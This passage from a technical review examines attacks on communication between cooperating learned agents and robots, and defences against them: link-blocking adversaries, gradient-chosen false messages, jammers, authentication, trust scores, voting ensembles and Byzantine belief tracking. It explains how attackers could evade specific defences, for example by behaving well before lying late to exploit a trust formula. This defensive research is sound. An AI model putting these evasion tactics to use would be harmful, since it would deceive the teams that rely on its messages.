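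The difficulty of starting communication probably contributes, since the robots use and practice with a link more if it happens to help early, while the other links stay undeveloped. When a busy link is lost, the robots lose its information and have had little practice in getting it elsewhere.

The 70% figure looks too high. In the paper's measurements of T2MAC in StarCraft, the busiest link has a frequency of 47.3 and the average link 28.6. Even if every link in the top 30% were as busy as the busiest, they would carry only half the traffic. The imbalance is still clear, since the busiest link carried almost six times as many messages as the quietest.

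An attacker may be able to find a swarm's most important member without breaking into the network. *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies* (2025) describes a prober, an agent trained to identify a swarm's leader by interacting with the swarm. The trained policy also worked with physical robots. The paper proposes training swarms against the prober so that they learn to move as if they had no leader.

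### Training against an adversary that blocks links

Ma and colleagues' defence, DMAC, starts with a team that has already learned to communicate. An adversary then learns which links would hurt the team most if lost. It has one decision-maker for every pair of agents, so $n(n-1)/2$ for a team of $n$, or 36 for the nine StarCraft units. At every step, each decision-maker either leaves its link open or blocks it in both directions.

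It chooses based on the two agents' observations and a summary of each agent's surroundings. The summary combines an agent's own properties, such as position, speed and health, with those of its neighbours, giving more weight to closer neighbours.

The adversary's reward rises when the team earns less and when the adversary blocks fewer links:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{\sum_t \gamma^t (w_1 r_t + w_2 k_t) + \xi}$$

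Here $r_t$ is the team's reward, $k_t$ is the number of blocked links, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights, and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Without $k_t$, the adversary could block every link and would never learn which ones are important.

The formula works as intended only if the sum stays on one side of zero. A sum of 1 gives the adversary a reward of about 1, while a sum of -100, which is far worse for the team, gives it about -0.01. This could matter in the traffic task, where the cars' penalties lower the sum and the count of blocked links raises it.

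During the adversary's training, a shared critic combines the decision-makers' estimates into one value for all their choices together. The weights are never negative, so a choice with a higher individual estimate never lowers the combined value. Each decision-maker can therefore choose on its own after training.

The team then relearns whom to talk to while the trained adversary blocks its most important links. Depending on those links now lowers the team's reward, so it learns to use others. The adversary appears to have finished learning by this stage, based on Ma and colleagues' description, although it still picks different links from moment to moment.

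They measured concentration by counting how often each link carried a message. The table gives the figures before and after DMAC.

| System and task | Busiest link | Quietest link | Average link | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, StarCraft | 47.3 → 42.5 | 8.2 → 15.2 | 28.6 → 28.4 | 14.0 → 9.0 |
| T2MAC, predator-prey | 44.2 → 36.5 | 8.5 → 15.5 | 23.9 → 26.1 | 12.6 → 7.2 |
| I2C, StarCraft | 51.2 → 41.2 | 8.0 → 15.0 | 30.0 → 28.2 | 13.6 → 8.8 |
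| I2C, predator-prey | 44.3 → 36.4 | 8.1 → 15.1 | 24.0 → 26.2 | 12.4 → 7.3 |

The spread fell by 35% to 43%. Total communication dropped slightly in StarCraft and rose by about 9% in predator-prey, so the teams mostly redistributed their messages.

Evenly spread traffic doesn't guarantee redundancy, however. If every robot sends each teammate something that nobody else knows, the traffic can be even, but blocking any link still loses information permanently. A more direct measure of redundancy would be how much the team's success falls when an attacker blocks its most important link, before and after the retraining.

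### How well DMAC resisted false messages

Ma and colleagues tested DMAC on four tasks: the StarCraft battle, a navigation task with seven agents, a traffic junction with ten cars, and predator-prey with eight agents. They used two test attackers, both different from the adversary in training. One used reinforcement learning to find the false messages that most reduce the team's reward, and the other sent random messages within the valid range.

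The next table shows T2MAC's success rate, in per cent, without an attack, under the learned attack, and with random messages. AME is Sun and colleagues' defence, which combines decisions based on random subsets of the messages. R-MACRL is Xue and colleagues' mixture of filters.

| Defence | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic junction | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 / 27.8 / 32.1 | 87.4 / 30.1 / 37.7 | 91.7 / 45.8 / 43.6 | 88.6 / 37.9 / 39.1 |
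| AME | 82.2 / 37.6 / 39.3 | 88.3 / 42.4 / 48.2 | 91.9 / 50.8 / 53.5 | 89.2 / 40.5 / 43.7 |
| R-MACRL | 80.9 / 33.2 / 36.7 | 84.9 / 39.8 / 42.6 | 90.8 / 47.4 / 49.1 | 88.0 / 38.2 / 40.2 |
| DMAC | 83.7 / 60.4 / 69.9 | 89.5 / 62.7 / 70.1 | 93.8 / 70.4 / 73.8 | 90.7 / 66.3 / 74.4 |

The results for I2C follow the same pattern. Over both systems and all four tasks, DMAC recovered between 54% and 66% of the performance the team lost to the learned attack, and it clearly beat the other two defences. Ma and colleagues claim an advantage of at least 47.9% over those defences under the learned attack. That figure is slightly too high for T2MAC, because DMAC's success rate in the traffic task was only 38.6% higher than AME's. They report these rates without margins of error.

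Encouragingly, practice against blocked links also helped the team against false messages, which it had not trained for. The likely reason is the dilution that Tu and colleagues saw when honest cars joined their system. But false messages are the harder problem because they may look normal, whereas a robot can tell when a blocked message is missing.

The learned attacker may not have adapted to the defence. Ma and colleagues write that the retrained T2MAC team won 60.4% of its StarCraft games "against the same attack", which could mean the same trained attacker or a new one trained in the same way. In the first case, the attacker had learned to exploit a team whose messages flowed along different links.

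The learned attacker also looks weak. In the traffic task, random messages hurt the undefended T2MAC team more than the learned attack did, and in the other tasks they did nearly as much damage. Either the random messages had a larger attack budget, or the learned attacker failed to find an attack as simple as sending noise. By contrast, learned attackers did far more harm than random changes in experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues.

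DMAC also raised the success rate by 2 to 6 points when there was no attack. Some of this gain could come from the extra training rather than the more even communication.

A simpler way to prepare a team for lost links is to drop them at random during training, but that can teach the team to manage without its messages. The most robust learned method in the experiments of *UC-PSRO* trained this way. Its success rate rose from 35% with all links working to 62% at a dropout rate of 0.75, so the swarm can't have been gaining much from its links. The same method trained without dropout stayed between 23% and 35%, and a hand-written controller that knew the objective's location succeeded almost every time. The task is therefore a poor guide to protecting a team that needs to communicate.

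### An attack that looks for the weakest link

Standen and colleagues built an attack that could test DMAC's central idea. To choose which messages to alter, the attacker calculates how strongly a small change to each one would push the receiving robot towards a bad action. For the message $m_{ij}$ that robot $i$ receives from robot $j$, the score is

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|$$

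where $L$ measures how far the robot is from making the mistake the attacker wants, and the sum runs over all the numbers in the message. The attacker alters the messages with the highest scores. If DMAC had removed a team's weak links, choosing messages in this way should do little more damage than choosing them at random.

Nobody has run that test yet. Standen and colleagues attacked only undefended teams, not DMAC or any other adversarially trained team. They suggest studying adversarial training in later work.

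Standen and colleagues attacked two communication systems. In the first, agents share everything they observe. The second is RIAL, the simpler of Foerster and colleagues' two methods, here limited to four possible messages. The table gives the normal reward and the lowest reward across Standen and colleagues' two main attacks and the three attack rates they tried.

| Task | Shared observations: normal | Shared observations: attacked | RIAL: normal | RIAL: attacked |
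|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Predator-prey, straight moves only | 42.4 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Predator-prey, diagonal moves allowed | 35.6 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Traffic, one junction | -1.33 | -18.3 | -1.85 | -2.08 |
| Traffic, four junctions | -28.2 | -218.4 | -25.8 | -27.1 |

The attacker deceived only one robot at a time, but in the larger traffic task it raised the average number of collisions per run from 0.14 to 18 when the cars shared their observations. The attacks harmed RIAL much less and had no significant effect on it in the first predator-prey game or the larger traffic task. In navigation, light attacks raised the reward of the team that shared observations from 1.56 to about 2, which suggests that the team had not learned the task very well.

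The attacker gained less than one might expect from choosing messages carefully. In the small traffic task, with attacks on about half the steps, one version of the attack lowered the reward to -9.82 when it ranked the messages and to -7.52 when it picked them at random. In the larger traffic task, ranking gave no advantage. But robots that share observations send everything to everyone, so these teams may never have had the concentrated links that Ma and colleagues found in T2MAC and I2C. In navigation and predator-prey, each robot also had only two teammates, so the attacker had few messages to choose from.

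### Escaping a jammer

A jammer drowns out messages with radio noise. Drones can respond by changing their frequency, transmission power, antenna direction or flight path, according to the survey *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025). Changing the flight path also changes which robots can hear one another. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Attacks* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that relay drones learned, without explicit programming, to position themselves to reduce interference while still reaching users on the ground.

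Changing frequency is another game in which predictability loses. Suppose two robots can use $K$ channels and a jammer can block one of them in each time slot. If the robots hop in a fixed pattern, a jammer that learns the pattern can block every message. If they pick a channel at random each time, they get through with probability

$$1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

whatever the jammer does. With ten channels, that is 90%. They can't guarantee more, because the jammer can also choose at random. The receiver has to know which channel comes next, so both robots need the same secret sequence.

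*Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder version with ten transmitter-receiver pairs. Each transmitter chooses a channel and a power level using only what its receiver senses, its previous choice and its previous reward. The pairs must avoid the jammer without interfering with one another.

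The jammer listens to one channel at a time and jams it if the combined power there reaches a threshold. After jamming, it either stays and sets the threshold to 0.4 or moves to the next channel and sets it to 0.2. If the power is below the threshold, it either stays with a threshold of 0.2 or moves on with a threshold of 0.4. The probabilities of staying and moving are fixed, so the jammer reacts to the swarm but doesn't learn from it.

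In the first experiments, the signals didn't fade and no two pairs could share a channel. Abolhassani and colleagues worked out the best possible average data rate for $N$ pairs on $M$ channels, with $M$ no larger than $N$:

$$R^\star = \frac{M-1}{N} R_{full} + \frac{1}{N} R_{quiet}$$

One pair transmits at full power on every channel except the jammer's, with data rate $R_{full}$. On the jammer's channel, one pair transmits just below the threshold, at the lower average rate $R_{quiet}$. Any remaining pairs stay silent. Of ten pairs, nine can use full power if there are ten channels, but only three can if there are four.

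The swarm learned with QMIX, which combines the agents' estimates under the same kind of rule as DMAC's critic. The swarm came close to the ideal rate when channels were plentiful, but with four channels it learned more slowly and fell further short. The transmitters kept switching channels according to what they sensed instead of settling on fixed ones. In a second, more realistic setting with fading signals, where distant pairs could share a channel, the swarm outperformed two hand-written rules.

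Some of this skill depends on the jammer keeping its thresholds fixed. A jammer that learned could lower them, and transmitting just below 0.2 or 0.4 would then stop working.

Other recent drone swarms also trained against jammers with set behaviour. Yuan and Wen (2026), in *A Curriculum-Learning-Assisted MAPPO-Based Algorithm for Dynamic Spectrum Access and Anti-Jamming*, taught a swarm first to avoid collisions between its own messages, then to spread heavy traffic over the channels, and finally to avoid jammers. The jammers, which they call intelligent, sweep across the channels or hop at random. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Federated Hierarchical DQN-Based Distributed Intelligent Anti-Jamming Method for UAVs*, used four types of jamming, including a tracker that follows the swarm's frequency. Their method made correct decisions only 1% more often than rival learned methods. A tracker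 has to detect each new frequency and retune before the drones move on, so if they hop fast enough, it can succeed only by predicting the next frequency.

Jammers that learn appear in work on smaller groups. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a jammer and a pair of drones both used reinforcement learning. The jammer chose its channel and power first, and then the drones responded.

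*Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (2025) considers a single user facing a jammer that adapts. A Nash equilibrium policy guarantees the user a minimum return however the jammer responds. According to the paper, earlier methods for learning such a policy needed long training while both sides kept changing, and they assumed that the user could see the jammer's choice at the start of each hop, which is generally impractical. The paper seeks a policy that improves on the equilibrium policy and takes less training. However, a user who departs from the equilibrium may get less than the guaranteed minimum if the jammer adapts again.

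### What parity checks and authentication can stop

A team can defend against some attacks on its messages without learning anything. In Wu and colleagues' predator-capture-prey experiments, the attacker changed only about 1.2 bits of each 16-bit message on average, so the parity bit they suggested would probably have caught many of the changes until the attacker learned to flip bits in pairs.

A receiver can also correct small changes if the team uses a limited set of messages. Standen and colleagues suggest replacing any message outside the set with the nearest valid one. In their version of RIAL, a message is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or -1, and the attacker can move it by a distance of up to 1. Neighbouring messages are 2 apart, so the receiver recovers the original exactly after any move shorter than 1. In general, the method corrects changes smaller than half the distance between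 the two closest messages. To get past it, the attacker has to replace one valid message with another, which the method can't detect.

Message authentication stops such replacements on the channel. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and sends the code with it. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. An attacker without the key has to guess the code, and a guess at a 64-bit code succeeds about once in $2^{64}$ attempts. The message should also include a counter, or the attacker could record a genuine message and send it again later. The added length is relatively large for short messages, since adding a 64-bit code to a 16-bit message makes it five times as long.

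With authentication, an interceptor can still spoil every message, but the receiver knows when it has received nothing valid. A listener with a sensor that is right 70% of the time can follow the scout when the code is valid and use its sensor otherwise, so its average never falls below 0.7. A team with several routes also needs only $c+1$ of them instead of $2c+1$. DMAC's adversary creates the same conditions in training, where messages go missing but are never false. Authentication and more evenly spread communication should therefore work well together against an interceptor.

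Parity checks and authentication don't stop a captured robot from sending false messages, because it can attach a correct parity bit and a valid authentication code to them. It also has any secret hopping sequence it shares with its teammates, and could pass the sequence to a jammer.

How much damage a captured robot can do depends on how the team distributes its keys. If all the robots share one key, a captured robot can pose as any of them. If each pair has its own key, the captured robot can send false messages only under its own name, but a team of nine would need 36 keys, with each robot holding eight. Honest teammates can then outvote the captured robot if enough of them know the same facts and the receiver keeps the messages separate. CommNet averages the messages before the robot acts, which discards the sender identities that the keys established. If only the captured robot can see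 the target, its teammates can't outvote it and can judge its messages only by their content or by its past reliability.

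## Can robots adjust during a mission without retraining?

A robot usually can't retrain during a mission, but it can remember what its teammates have sent and done, and use that to adjust how much it trusts them. The teams described so far trained in a simulator, so their experience covers only the attackers they met there. Adjusting during a mission lets a robot respond to the attacker it faces, though it has little evidence to use.

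The listener from the bit game shows what memory can add. Suppose it plays many rounds against the same attacker, never learns whether it chose the right site, and has the sensor that is right 70% of the time. An honest bit agrees with the sensor in 70% of rounds and a flipped bit in 30%. If the two agree in seven of the first ten rounds, the odds favour an honest channel over constant flipping by

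$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 30 \text{ to } 1$$

The listener can then follow the bit, or invert it if the evidence points the other way. Against either of these two attackers, it soon earns close to 1 point a round, compared with the 0.7 it would earn using the sensor alone.

An attacker that knows the rule can exploit it. Suppose the listener follows the bit whenever bit and sensor have agreed more often than not. The attacker leaves the bit alone for ten rounds, so agreements outnumber disagreements by about four, and then flips every bit. The listener keeps following the bit for about ten more rounds and goes to the wrong site each time. Its average return over the twenty rounds is 0.5, worse than using the sensor throughout. Memory also can't raise the guaranteed return above 0.7, because an attacker with no limit on flipping can still toss a coin each round to decide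 whether to flip the bit.

### Does the sender act on its own message?

One way to judge a message is to see whether the sender behaves as if it were true. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, built a defence on this idea. "Theory of mind" is psychology's term for working out what others know and intend. In their system, robots share their observations in readable form. The cooperative robots all have the same policy, so a receiver can use its own policy to work out what it would have done in the sender's place. It then calculates how much worse the sender's actual move was:

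$$\hat\rho = \hat V(s_j, \pi_i(s_j)) - \hat V(s_j, a_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the observation that robot $j$ reported, $\pi_i(s_j)$ is the move receiver $i$ would have made given that observation, and $a_j$ is the move $j$ made. The function $\hat V$ estimates the value of a move and comes from the critic, which these robots keep after training. If $\hat\rho$ is above a set threshold, the receiver counts the move as inconsistent with the message.

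Trust is the probability that the receiver will use a sender's messages, and it starts at 1. At each step, the receiver raises trust if the sender made the expected move and lowers it otherwise. An increase is 3.7 times the number of expected moves so far, divided by the number of steps. A decrease uses the number of unexpected moves instead.

Piazza and Behzadan tested the defence on Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task, with three cooperative robots and one self-interested one. They report the results only as graphs. The defended team covered about as much of the grid as a team with a message filter trained for the task. The rule rejected honest robots more often than it accepted the liar. Part of that imbalance is expected, because each cooperative robot judged two honest teammates and only one liar. The judgements became more accurate as a run went on.

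The published formula also changes trust sharply at first and slowly later. One inconsistent move at the second step lowers trust by 1.85, more than the full range of the trust scale. After 99 consistent steps, the first inconsistent move lowers it by only 0.04, and it takes five in a row to bring trust below one half. An attacker could therefore behave well for most of a run and lie near the end while losing little trust.

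The rule checks only whether a sender's move makes sense given its message, so a cleverer liar can pass by choosing lies that leave its own best move unchanged. A robot heading east could report the east truthfully but claim that the cells to the south are already covered, and its teammates would then stay out of the south. Worse, an interceptor could alter an honest robot's messages so that its moves no longer match them, and the team would stop listening to that robot.

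Piazza and Behzadan report no test of these attacks. Their self-interested robot learned to lie to an undefended team and did not train again once the defence was in place.

### Why an old filter fails on a retrained team

The filter in this comparison was a neural network that had learned what the team's ordinary messages look like. It turned each message into a short vector and rejected the message if the vector was too long, which worked well on the original team. Piazza and Behzadan then let the team re-adapt to the self-interested robot, as Blumenkamp and Prorok had done, and ran the old filter on the re-adapted team's messages. The filter no longer helped and rejected more honest messages than before. The theory-of-mind rule worked as well as before because it compares readable observations with moves and doesn't depend on the team's learned code.

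It is an open question whether Blumenkamp and Prorok's recovered teams learned to ignore the attacker by changing how they encoded their own messages. The filter's failure is indirect evidence that the encoding did change, because the filter began flagging honest messages as abnormal.

Two defences that work separately can therefore interfere with each other. Anything that changes how the robots communicate, including re-adaptation and retraining on new links, can make a filter trained earlier reject honest messages. Designers would have to train the filter last, or retrain the robots with a penalty for messages that the filter doesn't recognise. Piazza and Behzadan extend their conclusion to a more complex filter that Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok proposed in 2020, but tested only the simpler one. The same reasoning probably applies to any filter that learns what normal messages look like,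 including the two-stage filter of Xue and colleagues.

### Predicting what another car should send

A receiver can also predict a message before it arrives. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, by Parada and Angeloudis, applies this idea to simulated self-driving cars. In their system, TrustCommNet, each car predicts every other car's message from that car's position and past behaviour. A second network compares the prediction with the real message and gives a trust score. If the score is below a threshold, the car blocks the message and builds a replacement from the prediction and its own observation.

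They trained this system and two undefended ones, IC3Net and MAGIC, until each succeeded in over 99% of runs. They then introduced an attacker that was new to all three. The table shows the success rates at first exposure, in per cent.

| System | Highway | Intersection | Lane merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 75.5 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| MAGIC | 90.8 | 52.0 | 84.0 |
| TrustCommNet | 99.3 | 99.0 | 97.6 |

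At an intersection with eight cars, TrustCommNet stayed between 98.8% and 99.3% with one to five attackers. Five attackers leave only three honest cars, so a majority vote would have been useless. TrustCommNet doesn't need an honest majority because it judges each sender separately.

These numbers support the paper's claim of near-perfect performance without prior exposure, but only for one kind of attacker. That attacker used projected gradient descent to find changes to a message that made bad driving decisions more likely. It could change each number only by a limited amount, though the paper doesn't give the limit. Parada and Angeloudis don't say that it tried to keep the trust score above the threshold, the obvious goal for an informed attacker. A block that switches on at a threshold can also leave a gradient search without a direction to follow, a problem that Wang and colleagues found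 with attacks on HEAL. The attacker may have failed because its search was poorly suited to the defence. Parada and Angeloudis leave other types of attack to future work.

The paper also leaves unclear how much the cars relied on one another's messages. The training objective rewards accurate prediction and good driving, but has no term that trains the trust score to separate hostile messages from honest ones. If the trained system blocked most messages, hostile or honest, the cars would be driving on their own predictions and attacks on messages would hardly affect them. The paper reports neither the success rate of cars without communication nor the share of honest messages blocked, either of which would settle the question.

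With all checks of this kind, a message looks most suspicious when it is most useful, which is when it contains something the receiver couldn't have predicted. This includes the check in *Among Us*, where cars use teammates' messages only if their own detections stay largely the same. The checks also need some information that the attacker can't falsify. Piazza and Behzadan assume that a third party can verify each robot's location, and Parada and Angeloudis assume that the cars know where the others are. Neither assumption would hold against an attacker that could also fake positions.

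### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun and colleagues' defence, the ablated message ensemble, combines many decisions, each based on a small group of messages. It doesn't judge messages individually. During training, the robot faces no attacker and reads only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step. On a mission, it runs the same policy once for every possible group of $k$ messages. If it has a fixed list of moves, it makes the move chosen most often. If its actions are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median output in each dimension.

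The method assumes that fewer than half of the messages a robot receives are hostile. In a team of $N$, each robot receives $N-1$ messages, so the number of hostile ones, $C$, must satisfy $C < (N-1)/2$. The attacker may change those $C$ messages in any way.

An honest majority of messages doesn't ensure an honest majority of groups, because one false message contaminates every group that contains it. The group size $k$ has to be small enough that more than half of the groups are clean:

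$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The left side counts the groups with no hostile message, and the binomial on the right counts all groups. The next table shows this calculation for a robot that receives eight messages.

| Group size | All groups | Clean groups, two hostile messages | Clean groups, three hostile messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) |
| 2 | 28 | 15 (54%) | 10 (36%) |
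| 3 | 56 | 20 (36%) | 10 (18%) |

With two hostile messages, pairs of messages pass the test but triples fail it. With three hostile messages, the robot has to read one message at a time, even though most messages are still honest. Smaller groups tolerate more attackers but give the robot less information for each decision.

### What the certificate promises

When the robot chooses from a list of moves, the certificate guarantees that an attack can't make it choose a move that no clean group supports. In the example with pairs, two false messages contaminate 13 of the 28 votes, so a move with at least 14 votes must have support from at least one clean pair. If all 15 clean pairs agree, their choice wins whatever the attacker does. If one of them dissents, the attacker can add its 13 votes to that pair's vote and force a 14–14 tie.

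Disagreement among honest teammates weakens this guarantee. If the clean pairs split evenly over three moves, each gets five votes, and the attacker could win with 13 votes for a fourth. The robot can count the votes at every step and see when the guarantee no longer applies, but it must still choose a move without it.

Sun and colleagues also prove a minimum return for cases where enough votes agree at every step. Under attack, the robot then collects at least the lowest return its policy could get without an attack when it reads one random group per step. They suggest estimating this minimum by running the policy during training, but a limited number of runs will usually miss the worst case, so the estimate may be too high. The result also covers one robot at a time and assumes that its teammates follow fixed policies.

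For continuous actions, the robot takes the median suggestion, which always lies between the lowest and highest suggestions from clean pairs because they outnumber contaminated pairs by 15 to 13. The attacker can still push the median towards either end of that range. This is harmless if clean pairs suggest driving at 40 and 50 miles per hour, since any speed in between is also safe. But if some clean pairs suggest steering left of an obstacle and others suggest steering right, a median in the middle of the range would steer the robot into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist.

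Their bound on the return in the continuous case is much weaker than the guarantee about actions:

$$V_{attack} \ge V_{clean} - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{max}\, \epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

$V_{clean}$ is the expected return, with no attack, of the policy that reads one random group per step, and $V_{max}$ is the largest absolute value of any policy's expected return. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between any two actions within the honest range. For the same pairs of actions, $\epsilon_P$ is the largest sum of absolute differences in the probabilities of all possible next outcomes, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

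With a typical discount factor of 0.99, an $\epsilon_P$ of only 0.02 makes the subtracted amount about twice $V_{max}$, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. For a robot that moves precisely, $\epsilon_P$ can reach its maximum of 2, because two slightly different accelerations always lead to different positions. The bound is useful for such a robot only if the clean groups agree exactly.

### How the vote performed

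Sun and colleagues tested the defence against attackers trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the defended robot's reward, a kind of test that most of the other defences lack. In the main task, nine simulated robots search for food of their own colour and tell one another when they see food of another robot's colour. In the second, ten distributors share data on customer demand to decide how much stock to order. In both tasks the agents used pairs of messages, for which the theoretical guarantee covers up to two attackers.

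Rewards under one or two attackers were close to those without an attack. With three attackers, the guarantee no longer applied, but the method still did better than the alternatives. It also stayed accurate when nine agents classified handwritten digits with a learned communication code. The attackers may not have found the worst possible messages, but within the certified limits the guarantee about actions holds whether or not they did.

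In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues tried adversarial training, alternating between training the robot and training two attackers, but the resulting team was no more robust than one with no defence. Under strong attacks, both teams sometimes did worse than a robot that received no messages. Tu and colleagues had seen adversarial training succeed almost completely, but their attackers could change each number only slightly. Sun and colleagues think the size of the changes, the number of agents and the uncertainty about which channels were hostile made their case harder. In the food task, they shuffled the messages before the robot read them, which sped up learning but made it harder to track a suspicious sender.

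Reading fewer messages probably explains some of the ensemble's success. In the food task, a robot that read one random pair of messages at each step, without voting, did much better under attack than an undefended robot. It read at least one false message in only 13 of 28 cases, while the undefended robot read every false message at every step.

For large teams, Sun and colleagues suggest voting over a random sample of the groups. The guarantee then holds only with some probability, which can be low. In the example with eight messages, clean pairs are a majority in a sample of five only 57% of the time at each step, and a mission may have hundreds of steps.

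### When the vote can't work

The vote needs honest messages with overlapping information. If only one scout has seen the target, its message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote those 7 even when no message is corrupted. The certificate still holds, because the winning move comes from a clean pair, but that pair contains no information about the target.

Small teams can't use the method. In a team of three, each robot receives two messages, and the method requires that fewer than half be corrupted, so it can't tolerate even one captured teammate. Many of the tasks that Xue et al. and Yuan et al. used have teams of this size.

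Yuan and colleagues' comparison with MA3C went further beyond the assumption, because the attacker could alter every message. No group of any size was clean, so the certificate did not apply. Given the theory, a weak result is unsurprising under those conditions, and it doesn't show that the vote fails when most messages are honest. It does show that the two methods suit different threats. A vote is a reasonable defence against a few captured robots, but an interceptor that controls the whole channel can corrupt every vote.

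In their tests of DMAC, Ma and colleagues also found that the ensemble recovered only a small part of the loss. Too many false messages or too little overlap between honest ones could explain this.

An attacker that knows about the vote would try to control half the channels or attack when honest robots disagree. Sun and colleagues' attackers could have learned to exploit disagreement, since they trained on the robot's actual losses. Whether an attacker could realistically control half the channels depends on how hard it is to capture a robot.

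Removing some of the attackers' messages first would make the vote more robust. Sun and colleagues compared the action each message suggested by itself with the median over all messages. In a test with two hacked agents and six honest ones, the hacked agents' messages stood out. With 30 agents and three attackers, finding one attacker would let the robot use groups of eight messages instead of five. But an honest robot would also stand out if it alone had important information, and an attacker could learn to make its suggestions less extreme. Sun and colleagues did not test an attacker that tried to avoid detection.

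### Working out who is hostile

A robot can also keep a running estimate of which teammate has been compromised and choose its actions accordingly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained teams to do this in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. In a Byzantine failure, a team member may do anything, and the others don't know which member it is. The attacker in this work takes over a robot's actions but does not corrupt messages.

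At the start of each run, chance assigns every robot a type $\theta$, cooperative or hostile, and no robot sees the others' types. In training, half the runs had no hostile robot and the rest had exactly one, with each robot equally likely to be chosen. In a team of four, a robot therefore begins with a 12.5% belief that any given teammate is hostile. Suppose that teammate makes a move that a hostile robot would make 60% of the time and a cooperative one 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to

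$$\frac{0.125 \times 0.6}{0.125 \times 0.6 + 0.875 \times 0.1} \approx 46\%$$

A second such move raises it to about 84%.

Earlier methods, including those of Phan and colleagues, train one policy to do well on average over the starting probabilities. Li and colleagues instead let the policy depend on the updated belief:

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid H, b)} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)} \Big[ \min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s) \Big]$$

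Here $H$ is what the robot has seen so far, $b$ is its belief about who is hostile, $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the types are $\theta$. Using this belief, a robot can cooperate fully with teammates that appear safe and guard against one that doesn't. Phan and colleagues' factory agents couldn't do this.

Updating a belief with Bayes' rule requires the other robots' policies, which a robot doesn't have during a mission. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network with memory to estimate the belief about the robots' types from the robot's own observations, using the true types from the simulator as labels. They trained the attacker alongside the team and updated it more often so that it stayed close to a best response to the team.

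A proof shows that, as a run gets longer, the belief settles on the truth and the policy does at least as well in the worst case as one that uses only the starting probabilities. The proof assumes exact Bayesian updating and unlimited time. Neither assumption holds in a real mission, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the experiments.

### A test with newly trained attackers

Li and colleagues froze the finished policy and the belief network and trained new attackers against them. The attackers targeted each team member in turn, with five training runs for each. They could have learned to fool the belief network if that had helped their attacks.

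The tests covered three tasks. In the first, a matching game, two agents play 100 rounds and earn a point for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. With a hostile partner, a player can guarantee only about 50 points, by choosing at random, just as the listener could guarantee only half against unlimited flipping. In the second task, four agents collect food they must lift together. In the third, four StarCraft units fight three enemies, so the team still has equal numbers if one member turns hostile.

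In all three tasks, the team with beliefs scored close to the maximum possible under attack. It matched an ideal version that knew the true types from the start, and it did about as well as ordinary teams when nobody attacked. The same method without beliefs did worse under attack. Li and colleagues also tested the teams against random behaviour, distorted observations and attackers trained on other teams. Averaged over all the attacks, the team with beliefs beat the other methods by about 6% in the first two tasks and 25% in StarCraft.

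The results have some relevance to false messages, even though the robots sent none, because a unit's misleading movement had much the same effect. The hostile StarCraft unit couldn't shoot its teammates, and Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the food task, so the attacker had to do much of its damage by misleading the others. Against the team without beliefs, a hostile unit moved forward as if to help two damaged teammates. They retreated, and the enemy destroyed a third teammate that was even weaker.

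A robot could also use its beliefs about types to decide how much weight to give each sender. Yu, Wu and colleagues described cars in 2026 that do something similar by tracking which vehicles keep disagreeing with the last trusted frame. The experiments of Li and colleagues can't show whether beliefs learned from messages would remain reliable against a newly trained attacker.

Li and colleagues also tested teams with at most one attacker, which was hostile throughout the mission. Two hostile robots could support each other's behaviour, and a robot captured halfway through a mission would already have its teammates' trust. Li and colleagues describe teams with several attackers, and attackers that strike only now and then, as straightforward extensions, but they did not test them. Robots also need time to form beliefs. In a task like speaker-listener, one message about a colour can send the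 listener to the wrong landmark, so the damage may be done before there is any behaviour to learn from.

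## How far can the published tests be trusted, and do they extend to real robots?

Li and colleagues stopped training their belief-based team, then trained new attackers against it. Most defences against false messages have not been tested this way, so a good score may only mean that the attacker was weak. Nearly all the scores also come from simulators, where a failed run has almost no consequences.

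### A sound test, step by step

A good test tries to find the worst case for the finished team:

1. Freeze the defence. Robots may still update their memory or beliefs during a run, but nobody trains them further.
2. Train new attackers against the frozen team, each from a different random start.
3. Give each attacker at least as much training as the defence had, and keep going until the team's return stops falling.
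4. Vary what the attackers know, from the team's full network down to what they can observe on the channel.
5. Vary their attack budget and their objective.
6. Report the worst result beside the team's clean performance, which is how well it does when nobody attacks.

Testers need to train the attacker from several random starts because training can get stuck. If one run in three gets stuck, a test that trains the attacker only once will be misleading a third of the time. With three independent runs, the chance that all get stuck is $(1/3)^3$, about 4%. Extra starts don't help if every run gets stuck for the same reason, so testers should also try more than one kind of search.

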